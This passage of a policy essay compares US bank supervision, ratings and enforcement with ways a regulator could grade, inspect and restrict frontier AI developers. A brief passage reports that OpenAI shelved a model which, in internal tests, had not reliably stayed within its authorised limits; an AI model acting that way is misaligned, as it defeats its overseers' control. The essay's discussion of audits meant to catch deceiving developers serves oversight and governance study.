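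This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but the case was extreme. Supervision almost disappeared for two years, just after Congress had allowed savings institutions into unfamiliar kinds of lending, and many of these institutions had so little capital that their owners had little to lose. Moving a bank from an 18-month to a 12-month examination cycle would not necessarily have an effect of the same size.

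### What one earlier visit is worth

Supervisors spend more time on weak banks, so comparing banks that examiners visit often with banks they visit rarely gives misleading results. Rezende and Wu avoided this problem by comparing healthy banks just above and just below the size limit for the 18-month cycle. These banks are much alike, except that examiners must return sooner to those above the limit. From 1994 to 2012, the interval between examinations was about 98 days shorter for banks just above the limit. The limit rose from $250 million to $500 million during that time, so Rezende and Wu could also separate its effect from anything else that changes at those sizes.

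They estimated that shortening the interval between examinations by 100 days lowered the share of loans in serious arrears by 0.64 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1 percent. Loans written off fell by 0.09 points, compared with an average of about 0.4 percent, and return on equity rose by 1.68 points, compared with an average of about 12 percent.

These effects are surprisingly large for a visit that comes about three months earlier, so they call for some caution. The banks were also small. Bill Emmons's *Discussion of "The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance"* (2012) objected that an earlier draft offered no general evidence about large banks or other countries. More important here, every bank in the comparison was rated 1 or 2, so the study supports regular visits to healthy banks but cannot show what an extra visit does for a bank rated 3.

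*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, provides evidence on larger banks. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than a similar one elsewhere simply because the other banks in its district are smaller. Banks that received more attention held safer loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

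Supervision between visits also has measurable effects. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* finds that when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its off-site surveillance, the affected banks' market value relative to their assets fell by about 1 percent, and the banks manipulated their reported earnings more. Shareholders seem to benefit when regulators check the managers. Brazil's central bank uses software to find inconsistencies in banks' reports. Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik found that when it acted on these inconsistencies, banks corrected the credit risk they had reported and lent less to weak borrowers.

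None of these studies isolates the effect of more frequent visits after a poor rating, although *Supervising failing banks* (2026), by Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner, looks directly at distressed banks. The evidence for keeping examiners in place is much better than the evidence for any particular interval between examinations.

### Inspections that depend on a developer's grade

An AI regulator that graded developers could inspect those with poor grades more often and more thoroughly. No such system exists. The closest proposals concern supervision in general, and most would have regulators supervise every frontier developer closely, whatever its record.

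In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that supervision might be best able to manage risks without stifling innovation. His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision by officials' power to gather information and their wide discretion over how to use it. Wills would let them delay or reverse a model's release, or order changes to it. He accepts that supervisors can wield real power with limited accountability, but thinks they often do so effectively.

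Some advocates go further and want the same officials to follow one developer continuously. Companies learn to prepare for predictable inspections, and an outsider who comes once a year may not understand a complicated company. The cost is manageable when there are only a few frontier developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) suggests that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

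Officials in continuous contact with one company for years may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, and they still depend on its staff to choose which documents matter. Rotating officials between companies reduces the first risk but wastes some of what they have learned. Proposals for a new AI regulator differ on who should employ these officials.

How much inspectors can see matters as much as how often they come. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

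- **AAL-1** takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors test one system through its ordinary interface and accept most of what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** takes months at least. Auditors interview staff, read internal records and repeat some of the company's own tests.
- **AAL-3** lasts for years, with full access to the models and authority to examine any decision.
- **AAL-4** is continuous, and aims to catch a company that is deliberately deceiving its auditors.

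The paper roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. It also estimated that AAL-2 could be achieved by mid-2026, but AAL-3 no earlier than 2027.

The table is an illustration of how a regulator could combine these levels with a developer grade.

| Developer grade | Regular inspections | Access | Nearest level |
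|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Once a year | Internal records, staff interviews, tests with safeguards switched off | AAL-2 |
| 3 | Once a year, with a shorter follow-up every four months | As above, plus logs that the inspectors choose | AAL-2, moving towards AAL-3 |
| 4 or 5 | Inspectors always present | All models, records and decisions | AAL-3 |

The table starts at AAL-2 because Brundage and colleagues recommend that level for the most advanced companies. In the 1980s, banks rated 1 had the longest intervals between examinations, so an overly generous rating could remain uncorrected for more than two years. A bank-style schedule that gave well-graded AI developers only a light check would carry a similar risk. A developer that deceived its inspectors would earn a good grade and therefore receive less scrutiny. A regulator could limit that risk by choosing a few well-graded developers at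 random each year for a deeper inspection.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Like the resident examiners at the largest banks, these evaluators would be present whatever the grade, so a poor grade could only change their number or what they may see. The companies made these promises voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

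### How quickly an inspection goes out of date

AI models change faster than banks. One common measure of a model's abilities is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles every four months, which is close to estimates published in 2026, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in *t* months.

| Months between inspections | Doublings | Growth in task length |
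|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 12 | 3 | 8 times |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.2 times |

If the developer's best model could do a 16-hour task at one annual inspection, its best model at the next could do a 128-hour task, which is more than three working weeks. On the 18-month cycle for healthy small banks, it could do a task of about 360 hours, or nine working weeks. These figures assume that the length of task the best model can do doubles every four months. If it doubled every seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold in a year instead of eightfold. For banks, one estimate is that examination findings remain useful for 18 months to three years, and for less time if the bank is in trouble.

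Task length does not measure danger, and much of what inspectors would grade, such as how a company makes decisions, changes slowly. But the same safeguards can become inadequate when the model improves. A company's security may be good enough to protect a model that few people want to steal, but too weak a year later for one that a foreign intelligence service would try to steal. The grade could therefore become wrong even though the company's security had not changed.

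Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for annual audits. With task length doubling every four months, an annual audit would on average describe models from six months earlier, when task length was about a third of its current level. The time an audit takes limits how often it can be repeated. If an AAL-2 audit takes four months, task length doubles during the audit, and repeating it every four months would keep auditors permanently present.

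### Events or a calendar

A regulator could instead inspect a developer when something important happens, such as when it starts a training run above a set amount of compute, deploys a new model internally, releases it, or has a serious accident. Internal deployment is an especially useful trigger because a model may cause harm or be stolen before the public can use it.

The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission check providers of general-purpose AI models without following a fixed schedule. The Commission can request documents and information from a provider, and if the answers are not enough to judge whether the provider has complied with the Act, it can evaluate the model. It can also fine a provider that gives misleading information. These powers apply whatever the provider's history, but the Commission could use them more often on providers with a poor record.

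Inspections triggered by events have their own weakness, because someone has to notice the event. The developer usually knows first, and it may have reason to describe a major change as minor or divide it into several small ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. Savings institutions in the 1980s reported improving capital while their real capital fell, so a trigger based on those reports would not have gone off.

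Scheduled inspections don't depend on anyone reporting an event, but the company knows when the inspectors are coming. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or twice-yearly reviews for matters such as governance, event-based reviews for training runs and releases, and automatic monitoring for model behaviour that can change from day to day. For a fast-moving developer, events should prompt most inspections. Inspecting at least once in a fixed period, with some unannounced visits, would catch what nobody had reported.

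The same paper proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change materially. A regulator could apply this to developer grades by treating a company as a 3 from the day it finished training a much more capable model until inspectors had examined it. That would give the company a strong reason to call inspectors in early, but a shortage of inspectors would keep it at a 3 for longer. At the end of 1986, the FDIC was responsible for 1,814 commercial banks that had gone three years without an examination. Hiring could not quickly solve the problem, because new examiners needed three to five years to become fully qualified. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow more than 500-fold in three years, so an AI regulator would have to hire inspectors well before it expected to need them.

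## Permission to merge, start new activities or release models

A bank that wants to buy a rival, open a branch in another state or move into insurance usually needs a supervisor's consent, or must at least give notice. If the bank is rated 3, the law may forbid the plan. The bank may instead lose access to a faster procedure but still be able to apply in the ordinary way, or it may learn informally that an application would fail and never submit one. For a bank that plans to grow, any of these can cost more than a few extra basis points on its deposit insurance premium.

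### "Well managed" status

Most US banks belong to a holding company, which may own banks and businesses closely related to banking. In 1999 Congress allowed holding companies that meet certain conditions, called financial holding companies, to also underwrite insurance, deal in securities, and buy stakes in ordinary businesses to resell later. Under section 1843 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a financial holding company can start or buy one of these businesses and notify the Federal Reserve within 30 days afterward, but it needs prior approval for a purchase of more than $10 billion in assets.

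To use these powers, the holding company and every bank it owns must be well capitalised and well managed. A bank counts as well managed only if its composite and management ratings are each 1 or 2, according to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *What the FFIEC's Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026). A group with twenty banks fails the test if examiners give even the smallest one a 3 for management.

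The largest holding companies are also rated under a separate system, and they have to pass at both the holding company and bank levels. At the end of 2024, 23 of 36 large institutions did not count as well managed, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve relaxed that system in late 2025 and expected seven more companies to gain well-managed status. *Hot Topics in Bank Regulation and Supervision* (Bloomfield, 2026) points out that only three of the seven could fully regain their powers, because the others owned a bank with a CAMELS composite or management rating of 3 or worse.

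### When a group loses the status

A financial holding company must tell the Federal Reserve within 15 days of learning that one of its banks is no longer well managed, according to an older text of the rule on LegalFix. The Federal Reserve then sends the company a notice describing the fault, and the company has 45 days to sign an agreement to correct it. Until the company corrects the fault, the Federal Reserve may limit what any company in the group does. The group also needs approval to start or buy another business under the wider powers of a financial holding company, though it keeps the businesses it already has.

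If the fault remains after 180 days, the Federal Reserve may order the company to sell its bank. The company can choose instead to give up every business that an ordinary bank holding company could not own. The Federal Reserve can also extend the deadline. American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that fewer than half of large banks were well managed from 2021 until the recent change. The big groups still own both banks and securities firms, so in practice the penalty is mostly a freeze on new ventures that lasts until the bank fixes its problems.

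How severe that freeze is depends on the company's plans. A rating of 3 can be a mild penalty for a group that only takes deposits and makes loans, since it loses powers it was not using, but a severe one for a group whose plans to build an insurance business may be delayed by years.

The law is stricter about the separate rating for lending in a bank's own community. If any bank in the group has a poor community-lending rating, the agencies must, with a few exceptions, forbid the group to start or buy businesses under the wider powers. The Federal Reserve may approve a new venture for a group that is not well managed, but it cannot waive this prohibition.

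### Quicker procedures for well-rated banks

Other rules affect only how long a bank has to wait. A holding company that wants to enter a business closely related to banking must normally give 60 days' notice, a period the Federal Reserve can extend. A well-managed company may start many of these businesses immediately and report them within 10 business days, or make a small purchase after 12 business days' notice.

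A group can use the quicker route into ordinary bank-related business only if its main bank is well managed, the banks that hold at least 90 percent of its risk-weighted assets are also well managed, and no bank in the group is rated 4 or 5. A group with a small bank rated 3 would therefore lose its powers as a financial holding company but keep access to the quicker route.

The OCC has its own fast track for "eligible banks", which are well capitalised, have a composite rating of 1 or 2, have satisfactory ratings for community lending and consumer compliance, and are normally free of formal orders. The definition sets no requirement for the management rating. When two eligible banks merge and the smaller has no more than half the assets of the larger, the merger is automatically approved on the 15th day after the public comment period closes, unless the OCC intervenes. The comment period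 normally lasts 30 days, so a merger can be approved in about 45 days.

The OCC ended this procedure in January 2025 and restored it a few months later. It argued in *Business Combinations Under the Bank Merger Act; Rescission* (2025) that reviewing healthy banks' applications quickly lets it concentrate on new, complex or risky ones.

National banks with less than $30 billion in assets no longer need a minimum composite rating to use the OCC's faster application procedures, under a rule that took effect on 3 April 2026. They must be well capitalised and must not be under an order to improve their finances. One commenter asked the OCC to also require a good community-lending record and a clean record on consumer protection. The OCC declined, saying in the Federal Register that it would consider such matters where they bore on a particular application.

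The OCC reasons that smaller banks usually do simpler and less risky business. A $20 billion bank rated 3 can therefore use a procedure that a $40 billion bank with the same rating cannot. The OCC can remove an application from the fast track, so the rating probably still influences some decisions, but it no longer automatically disqualifies a smaller bank.

### Expansion across state lines

Good management is a legal condition for expanding into other states. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve may approve a holding company's purchase of a bank in another state only if the company is well capitalised and well managed. When banks from different states merge, the responsible agency must find that the combined bank will be well managed. A similar condition applies to a bank opening its first branch in a new state.

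The merger rule concerns the combined bank, so a buyer rated 3 could argue that it would gain better managers from the other bank. That argument would not help under the rule for holding companies, which concerns the buyer as it is now.

### Applications that supervisors discourage

No statute bars a bank rated 3 from merging with another bank in its own state. The agency reviewing the merger must weigh the banks' finances and management, competition, the needs of local customers, financial stability and the banks' record of combating money laundering. It may approve the merger if these factors are satisfactory on the whole.

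The Federal Reserve (2014) explained in its letter SR 14-2 how ratings affect that judgement. It expects a bank with a less than satisfactory rating to fix the underlying problem before applying to expand. It has also generally viewed applications unfavourably when a bank had a 3 for management or capital, even if its composite rating was satisfactory. To get a rare exception, a bank must have made notable progress on the supervisors' concerns and must show that the purchase would strengthen the organisation without distracting its managers from existing problems.

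The letter is guidance, and the Federal Reserve has stated in its regulations since 2021 that guidance lacks the force of law. The letter appears to still be in effect, as the copy on the Federal Reserve's website carried no notice of withdrawal in May 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants simpler merger reviews, but according to JD Supra's *Regulatory Realignment* (2026), the Federal Reserve had made no formal proposal by February.

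Denial counts understate how often applications fail, because Federal Reserve staff who intend to recommend a denial tell the applicant first so that it can withdraw. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026) counts 942 applications of all kinds that reached an outcome in 2025. The Federal Reserve approved 886 and denied one, and applicants withdrew 38. From 2009 to 2012, applicants withdrew about 700 of roughly 7,000 applications. More than a third of those withdrawals, well over 200, followed problems that would have led staff to recommend denial.

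Withdrawals fell from 17 percent of outcomes in 2009 to 7 percent in the first half of 2014, according to the Federal Reserve's *Semiannual Report on Banking Applications Activity* (2014), and to about 4 percent in 2025. Banks' recovery from the financial crisis probably explains part of the fall. After 2014, banks could also read the letter and decide not to apply. The published figures leave out applications that were never filed, so they cannot show how many mergers poor ratings prevent.

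### A sound bank with a 3 for management

Suppose a bank with $4 billion in assets has ample capital, good loans and steady profits, but its examiners find that it often misses suspicious payments. They give it a composite rating of 2 and a management rating of 3. Its parent is a financial holding company that owns a small insurer, and the bank wants to buy a rival with $800 million in assets.

| Plan | Effect of the management rating |
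|---|---|
| Keep the insurer | Allowed while the parent works through a correction agreement |
| Buy a second insurer | Needs the Federal Reserve's prior approval |
| Merge with the rival in the same state, as a national bank | The fast track is still open, but the OCC may remove the application from it |
| Merge with the rival in the same state, as a state member bank | Legally possible, but the Federal Reserve discourages it |
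| Merge with the rival in another state | Forbidden unless the agency finds that the combined bank will be well managed |

The bank's charter affects how quickly it could get a decision. As a national bank, it could in theory get one in 45 days, because the OCC's definition of an eligible bank does not include the management rating. The OCC would still have to consider the bank's managers and its record of combating money laundering, and might well remove the application from expedited review. If the parent also had to buy the rival's holding company, the Federal Reserve would normally have to approve that purchase too.

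A state member bank would deal with the Federal Reserve from the start. It would have to argue that managers who cannot monitor their own customers' payments are ready to take on another bank's customers. Merger reviews at the Federal Reserve took 85 days on average in 2025, and 142 days when members of the public objected. Even if the merger is approved, the wait can do harm, because the other bank's staff and customers may leave or another buyer may appear. Bloomberg Law's *Fed Aims to Speed Up Bank Merger Reviews With Better Tracking* (2026) reports that median merger review times for the smallest community banks rose by 40 percent between 2021 and 2024. Access to a quicker procedure was therefore worth more in those years.

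Most managers in this position would probably repair the payment controls first and hope that the rival was still for sale. That is a reasonable result for this merger, since a larger bank with the same weak controls would miss more suspicious payments. It is harder to justify the obstacle to buying an insurer by pointing to weak payment controls. That obstacle works as an incentive to repair them, and how much it burdens the parent depends on whether the parent wanted an insurer.

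The bank might not receive a 3 under the FFIEC's proposed revision of CAMELS. Debevoise explains that a management rating of 3 would generally require a material financial risk, unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant violations of law. If the examiners thought the missed payments met none of those conditions, the bank would keep its 2 and all these permissions.

### Release conditions that depend on a developer's grade

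The nearest AI counterpart would be a rule that tied the conditions for releasing a model to the company's grade. A developer with a good grade might only have to give notice, while one with a poor grade would have to wait for officials to review its evidence. No government is known to have such a rule.

If a new model were expected to bring in $10 billion a year, delaying its release by 90 days would postpone or lose about $2.5 billion in revenue. A surcharge at bank rates would cost a developer with $50 billion in revenue $65 million at most. Officials could therefore influence a developer far more by delaying a release than by raising its fees, but a mistaken grade would then also do far more damage.

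Most proposals for controlling releases apply to the model rather than the company. Under approval regulation, officials require experiments on each product and then decide whether to allow its sale, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell found that this approach would fit frontier AI badly if copied unchanged. A drug is a fixed substance, while a model changes with each update and with the software that other companies attach to it. Also, nobody can yet list the harms that the experiments should look for.

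Licensing can apply to a company, a model or an activity. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, 2023) considers it alongside safety standards and a duty to report to regulators. The paper suggests that governments might require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one, but that only the most dangerous activities would justify this. A licence is normally either granted or refused. Banks need a charter, which is a licence to operate, and their rating then affects how much freedom they have. A grade for AI developers could work with or without a licence.

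*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the law should concentrate on companies and criticises rules that apply only to models above a set amount of training compute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That year OpenAI introduced o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer on each question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold.

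Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that officials could count training compute consistently. Officials would have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the compute that a developer used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the rules cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on, for instance, AI research and development. The rules could then deal with everything a developer does, including things that testing a finished model would not reveal, such as how the developer protects secret algorithms and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

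The proposed spending test would determine which companies the law covers, and a grade would determine how strictly it treats each one. The test could miss a small company that cheaply copied the leaders' methods and released a capable model. That company would have no grade, so officials would still need a way to stop an ungraded developer from releasing a dangerous model.

### An illustrative schedule

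The table is an invented example of how a regulator could combine a developer grade with release conditions. The periods are only meant to show the differences between grades.

| Situation | Public release | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer grade of 1 or 2 | The developer files its test results 30 days ahead and may go ahead unless officials object | It gives notice when use begins |
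| Developer grade of 3 | Officials review the model for up to 90 days, and the developer must then offer it to a limited group for 60 days | It gives notice in advance, keeps logs that inspectors can read, and has staff approve any change the model makes to training or security systems |
| Developer grade of 4 or 5 | No release of a more capable model until the developer corrects its faults | Only for testing the model and improving safeguards |
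| Any grade, if the model exceeds a set danger threshold | Full review of the model | Officials approve the safeguards before wider use |

If two developers filed on 1 March, the one with a grade of 2 could release its model to everyone on 31 March, while the one with a grade of 3 might have to wait until 29 July. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, its rivals could by then have models that handle tasks twice as long.

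The top row resembles the OCC's fast track, in which an application succeeds unless the agency objects in time. This rule prevents a slow or understaffed office from blocking a careful company. The schedule reverses the rule for a developer with a grade of 3, which cannot release its model until officials approve it. The regulator would then need enough reviewers to finish within the 90 days, or delays would increase the penalty without anyone having decided to increase it.

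A staged release gradually gives more people access, so that problems can appear while the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing small versions first and the largest only after nine months. Stages help less when a developer publishes the model itself, because people can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. A regulator could reasonably require a full review before a developer with a grade of 3 publishes a model this way.

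The schedule includes limits on internal deployment because a ban on public release would not affect a developer that used its best model only inside the company, for example to write code for the next one. Some companies may not plan to sell anything for years. When Safe Superintelligence started in 2024, its founders said it would release no product until it had built a safe system more capable than people. A ban on release alone would give such a company little reason to improve its grade.

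Banking practice also suggests some exceptions. The Federal Reserve may let a bank with a poor community-lending rating open a branch if the branch would address the weakness that caused the rating. Similarly, a developer with a grade of 4 should be able to release a security fix or a safer version of a model already in use. Officials would have to check that the safer version was not also much more capable.

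### What governments and companies already do

Governments can already restrict AI models without grading the developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, or to reduce a serious risk that the Commission's evaluation has found. The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider first and can make the provider's commitments binding if they are adequate. These commitments resemble the correction agreements that financial holding companies sign. The Commission's powers took effect in August 2026. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

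In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models. Claims Journal reported the following month that Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws had alarmed officials. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that these steps were disproportionate to the problems officials had identified.

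Developers also complained that the measures were improvised. A bank can look up the consequences of a rating of 3 in advance, but Anthropic had no comparable rules to consult. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a plan for an independent regulator similar to Finra, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a similar body in which technical experts would review models. These plans would make decisions more predictable, but they concern tests of models, and neither would grade the company.

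Companies imposed other restrictions on themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). It began a limited release the following month (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026).

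OpenAI then shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. After an incident in September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models. No official required any of these steps, and the company could reverse them when it chose.

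### A good company with a dangerous model

Critics of a grade-based rule can object that a well-run company may build a dangerous model and a badly run company may build a harmless one. OpenAI's experience supports this objection, because within a month the company released GPT-6 Astra under limits and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Any official grade for OpenAI would probably have been the same in both cases, so officials could not have used it to decide which model to hold back.

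Bank ratings have a similar weakness, since many banks that failed in the 1980s and early 1990s had a rating of 1 or 2 two years earlier. But a bank's rating covers most of what could ruin the bank, including its loans, funding and management. A developer grade based on security, honesty and internal controls would leave out the capabilities of the next model, which might be the main source of danger.

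The grade can still tell officials how far to trust the developer's own tests. Suppose that a share *d* of new models is dangerous, that a developer's tests catch a share *c* of those, and that safe models always pass. Then

share of passing models that are dangerous = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)]

If one model in ten is dangerous and a well-run developer catches 90 percent of them, about 1.1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If a badly run developer catches only 60 percent, the share is 4.3 percent. A model that passes is therefore about four times as likely to be dangerous if it comes from the badly run developer, which is a good reason to review that developer's models more closely.

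But suppose the next generation is more capable, and half of the models are dangerous. The well-run developer's tests still catch 90 percent of the dangerous ones, yet 9.1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, twice the share for the badly run company in the earlier generation. A good grade should not excuse a developer from a full review once its models reach a dangerous level, which is why the last row of the schedule applies to every grade. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much better a well-run developer's tests are.

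The reverse case, a harmless model from a badly run company, is easier to handle. Officials could exempt a model that was clearly less capable than others already on the market, such as a small translation program. Models near the frontier that the developer calls harmless are harder to judge, because a company with poor controls may not know what its model can do, and officials would have only its word until they had tested the model themselves. Testing would delay the release of some safe models. Whether that delay is justified depends on how dangerous the rare unsafe model could be, and on how accurately officials can tell a grade of 2 from a grade of 3.

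## Limits on growth, from asset caps to compute caps

A developer that must wait to release a model can still train a more powerful one and use it internally. Bank supervisors can impose a stronger restriction by forbidding a bank to grow. They rarely do this to a large bank, and usually through an enforcement action, which a poor rating makes more likely.

### From a poor rating to an order

Enforcement actions are either informal or formal. The usual informal action is a memorandum of understanding, in which the bank's directors promise to fix specific problems. The agencies do not publish it and cannot fine a bank for breaking it, though a breach may lead to a harsher action. Regulators use informal actions for milder problems, or when they trust the managers to fix them, according to *Deposit Insurance* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

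The main formal action is a cease-and-desist order. The agencies publish it, a federal court can enforce it, and a bank that breaks it can be fined. Banks have typically signed a memorandum if rated 3 and received an order if rated 4 or 5. Under an older manual, the FDIC took formal action against every bank it supervised that was rated 4 or 5 if it found evidence of unsafe or unsound practices, with exceptions for banks that were clearly improving.

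The law on these orders is section 1818 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, which appears in the Federal Reserve's *Termination of Status as Insured Depository Institution*. The agency serves the bank with a notice of charges and holds a hearing 30 to 60 days later. If it finds the charges proved, it can issue an order that takes effect 30 days later. Most banks consent instead, so many of these orders are called consent orders. If delay could make the bank insolvent or seriously weaken it, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. The bank then has ten days to ask a court to block it.

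An order can require a bank to compensate customers, sell loans, cancel contracts or hire qualified officers whom the agency approves. It can also restrict the bank's growth, and this power is the legal basis for asset caps on large banks.

The agency needs a legal ground, such as a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". A poor rating is not a ground in itself, but under section 1818(b)(8) the agency may deem a bank to be engaging in an unsafe or unsound practice if its latest examination gave it a 3 or worse for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity and it has not corrected the fault. The provision omits the composite rating, capital (which has its own rules) and sensitivity to market risk (which examiners did not grade until 1997).

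For almost nine years, the OCC came close to making enforcement orders automatic for banks with poor ratings. In 2017 it adopted a presumption of formal action against all banks rated 3, not only those with a poor management grade, according to the law firm Covington (2017). The consultancy FedFin (2023) found a similar presumption of public action in the OCC's 2023 manual, for banks rated 3 either overall or for management. A new appendix to that manual listed limits on growth among the responses to "persistent weaknesses", which could mean ratings of 3 or worse for more than three years (ABA Banking Journal, 2023).

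The OCC (2026) deleted the appendix in August 2026. Under its new manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), examiners normally give a bank a chance to fix a problem before taking enforcement action, and then choose the mildest action that will work. The main part of the manual ties ratings to only one measure, a higher minimum capital ratio for a bank with, for example, a capital rating of 3 or a composite rating of 4. The Federal Reserve has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

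Section 1818(b)(8) is still law, but the OCC and the FDIC now define an unsafe practice more narrowly, so they are unlikely to use the provision against a profitable bank whose only weak rating is a 3 for management.

Restrictions on hiring are more automatic. A bank is in "troubled condition" if it is rated 4 or 5, and usually also if it is under a formal order about its finances. A bank in troubled condition must give its supervisor at least 30 days' notice before it appoints a director or senior executive, and the supervisor can veto the choice. The veto can stop a failing board from replacing one bad manager with another, but having to wait for approval to join a bank in trouble may put off good candidates.

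### Growth limits that follow capital

Prompt corrective action limits growth without reference to the rating. Regulators sort banks into five categories by their capital ratios, and a bank is undercapitalised if it misses any one minimum, such as a leverage ratio (core capital divided by total assets) of 4 percent.

Section 1831o of the U.S. Code bars an undercapitalised bank from increasing its average assets from one quarter to the next unless the regulator has accepted a plan to restore the bank's capital, the growth fits the plan, and the bank's ratio of tangible equity to assets is rising fast enough. The bank also needs approval to buy a company, open a branch or start a new line of business. If its capital falls further, the regulator can order it to shrink.

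Suppose a bank has $5 billion in assets and $190 million in core capital, so its leverage ratio is 3.8 percent. It could get back to 4 percent by raising $10 million in capital or by shrinking to $4.75 billion in assets. If it grew to $5.5 billion without raising capital, the ratio would fall to about 3.5 percent. The best argument for an automatic limit on growth is that growing without new capital lowers the ratio further.

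Congress made these limits mandatory in 1991, removing much of regulators' discretion, during a crisis in which more than 2,900 banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Critics blamed regulators for acting too late and too gently. Officials had reason to wait, because restraining a weak bank caused visible trouble and waiting might turn out well. Meanwhile, the owners of a nearly insolvent bank had little left to lose by taking large risks.

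The drawback is that capital usually falls only after something else has gone wrong. GAO studied 18 banks and savings institutions that came under these rules between 2001 and 2005. All 18 were on a regulator's watch list by the time their capital category fell, and most were already under an enforcement action. The mandatory rules therefore worked as a backstop to supervisors' judgement. The sample was small, not random, and drawn from good years.

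A rating can still bring a well-funded bank under some of these limits. After notice and a hearing, a regulator may treat a bank as if it were in a lower capital category because of a practice deemed unsafe under section 1818(b)(8). A bank with adequate capital and an uncorrected 3 for management could therefore face the growth freeze. By 2007, only the OCC had reclassified a bank.

| Route to a growth limit | Trigger | Must the regulator act? |
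|---|---|---|
| Prompt corrective action | A capital ratio below the minimum | Yes |
| Reclassification into a lower capital category | Unsafe condition, or an uncorrected 3 or worse in one of four components | No |
| Safety-and-soundness order | Failure to submit or carry out a plan to meet basic standards | It must order a correction, but a growth limit is optional |
| Cease-and-desist order | Unsafe practice or violation | Rarely, and a growth limit is optional |

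### Wells Fargo and TD

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the assets of Wells Fargo, then one of the four largest US banks. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its staff had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The cap limited the company's total assets, averaged over two quarters, to their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, but Wells Fargo could still replace one kind of asset with another.

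To have the cap lifted, the company had to write plans to improve board oversight and risk control, get the Federal Reserve to accept them, carry them out and pass an independent review. Under the order, the first review was expected by the end of September 2018. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, after more than seven years.

Wells Fargo expected the cap to cost it $300 million to $400 million in 2018, less than 2 percent of its 2017 profit. The cost rose as its rivals expanded. By the end of 2024 its assets were slightly below their 2017 level, while JPMorgan Chase's had risen by about 58 percent and Bank of America's by about 43 percent. If Wells Fargo had grown as fast as Bank of America, it would have had roughly $850 billion more in assets and, at a return of 1 percent, earned about $8.5 billion more a year. This estimate is crude, since a bank with such a damaged reputation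 might have grown more slowly than its rivals even without the cap.

The cap also restricted lending that the government wanted, so in April 2020 the Federal Reserve exempted loans that Wells Fargo made under two pandemic programmes for businesses, on condition that the bank gave up the profit from them.

The bank spent heavily on controls during those years, but it was also dealing with fines, other orders and two changes of chief executive, so nobody can say how much of the repair was due to the cap. Studies of enforcement actions across many banks are a better guide to the usual effects of such actions.

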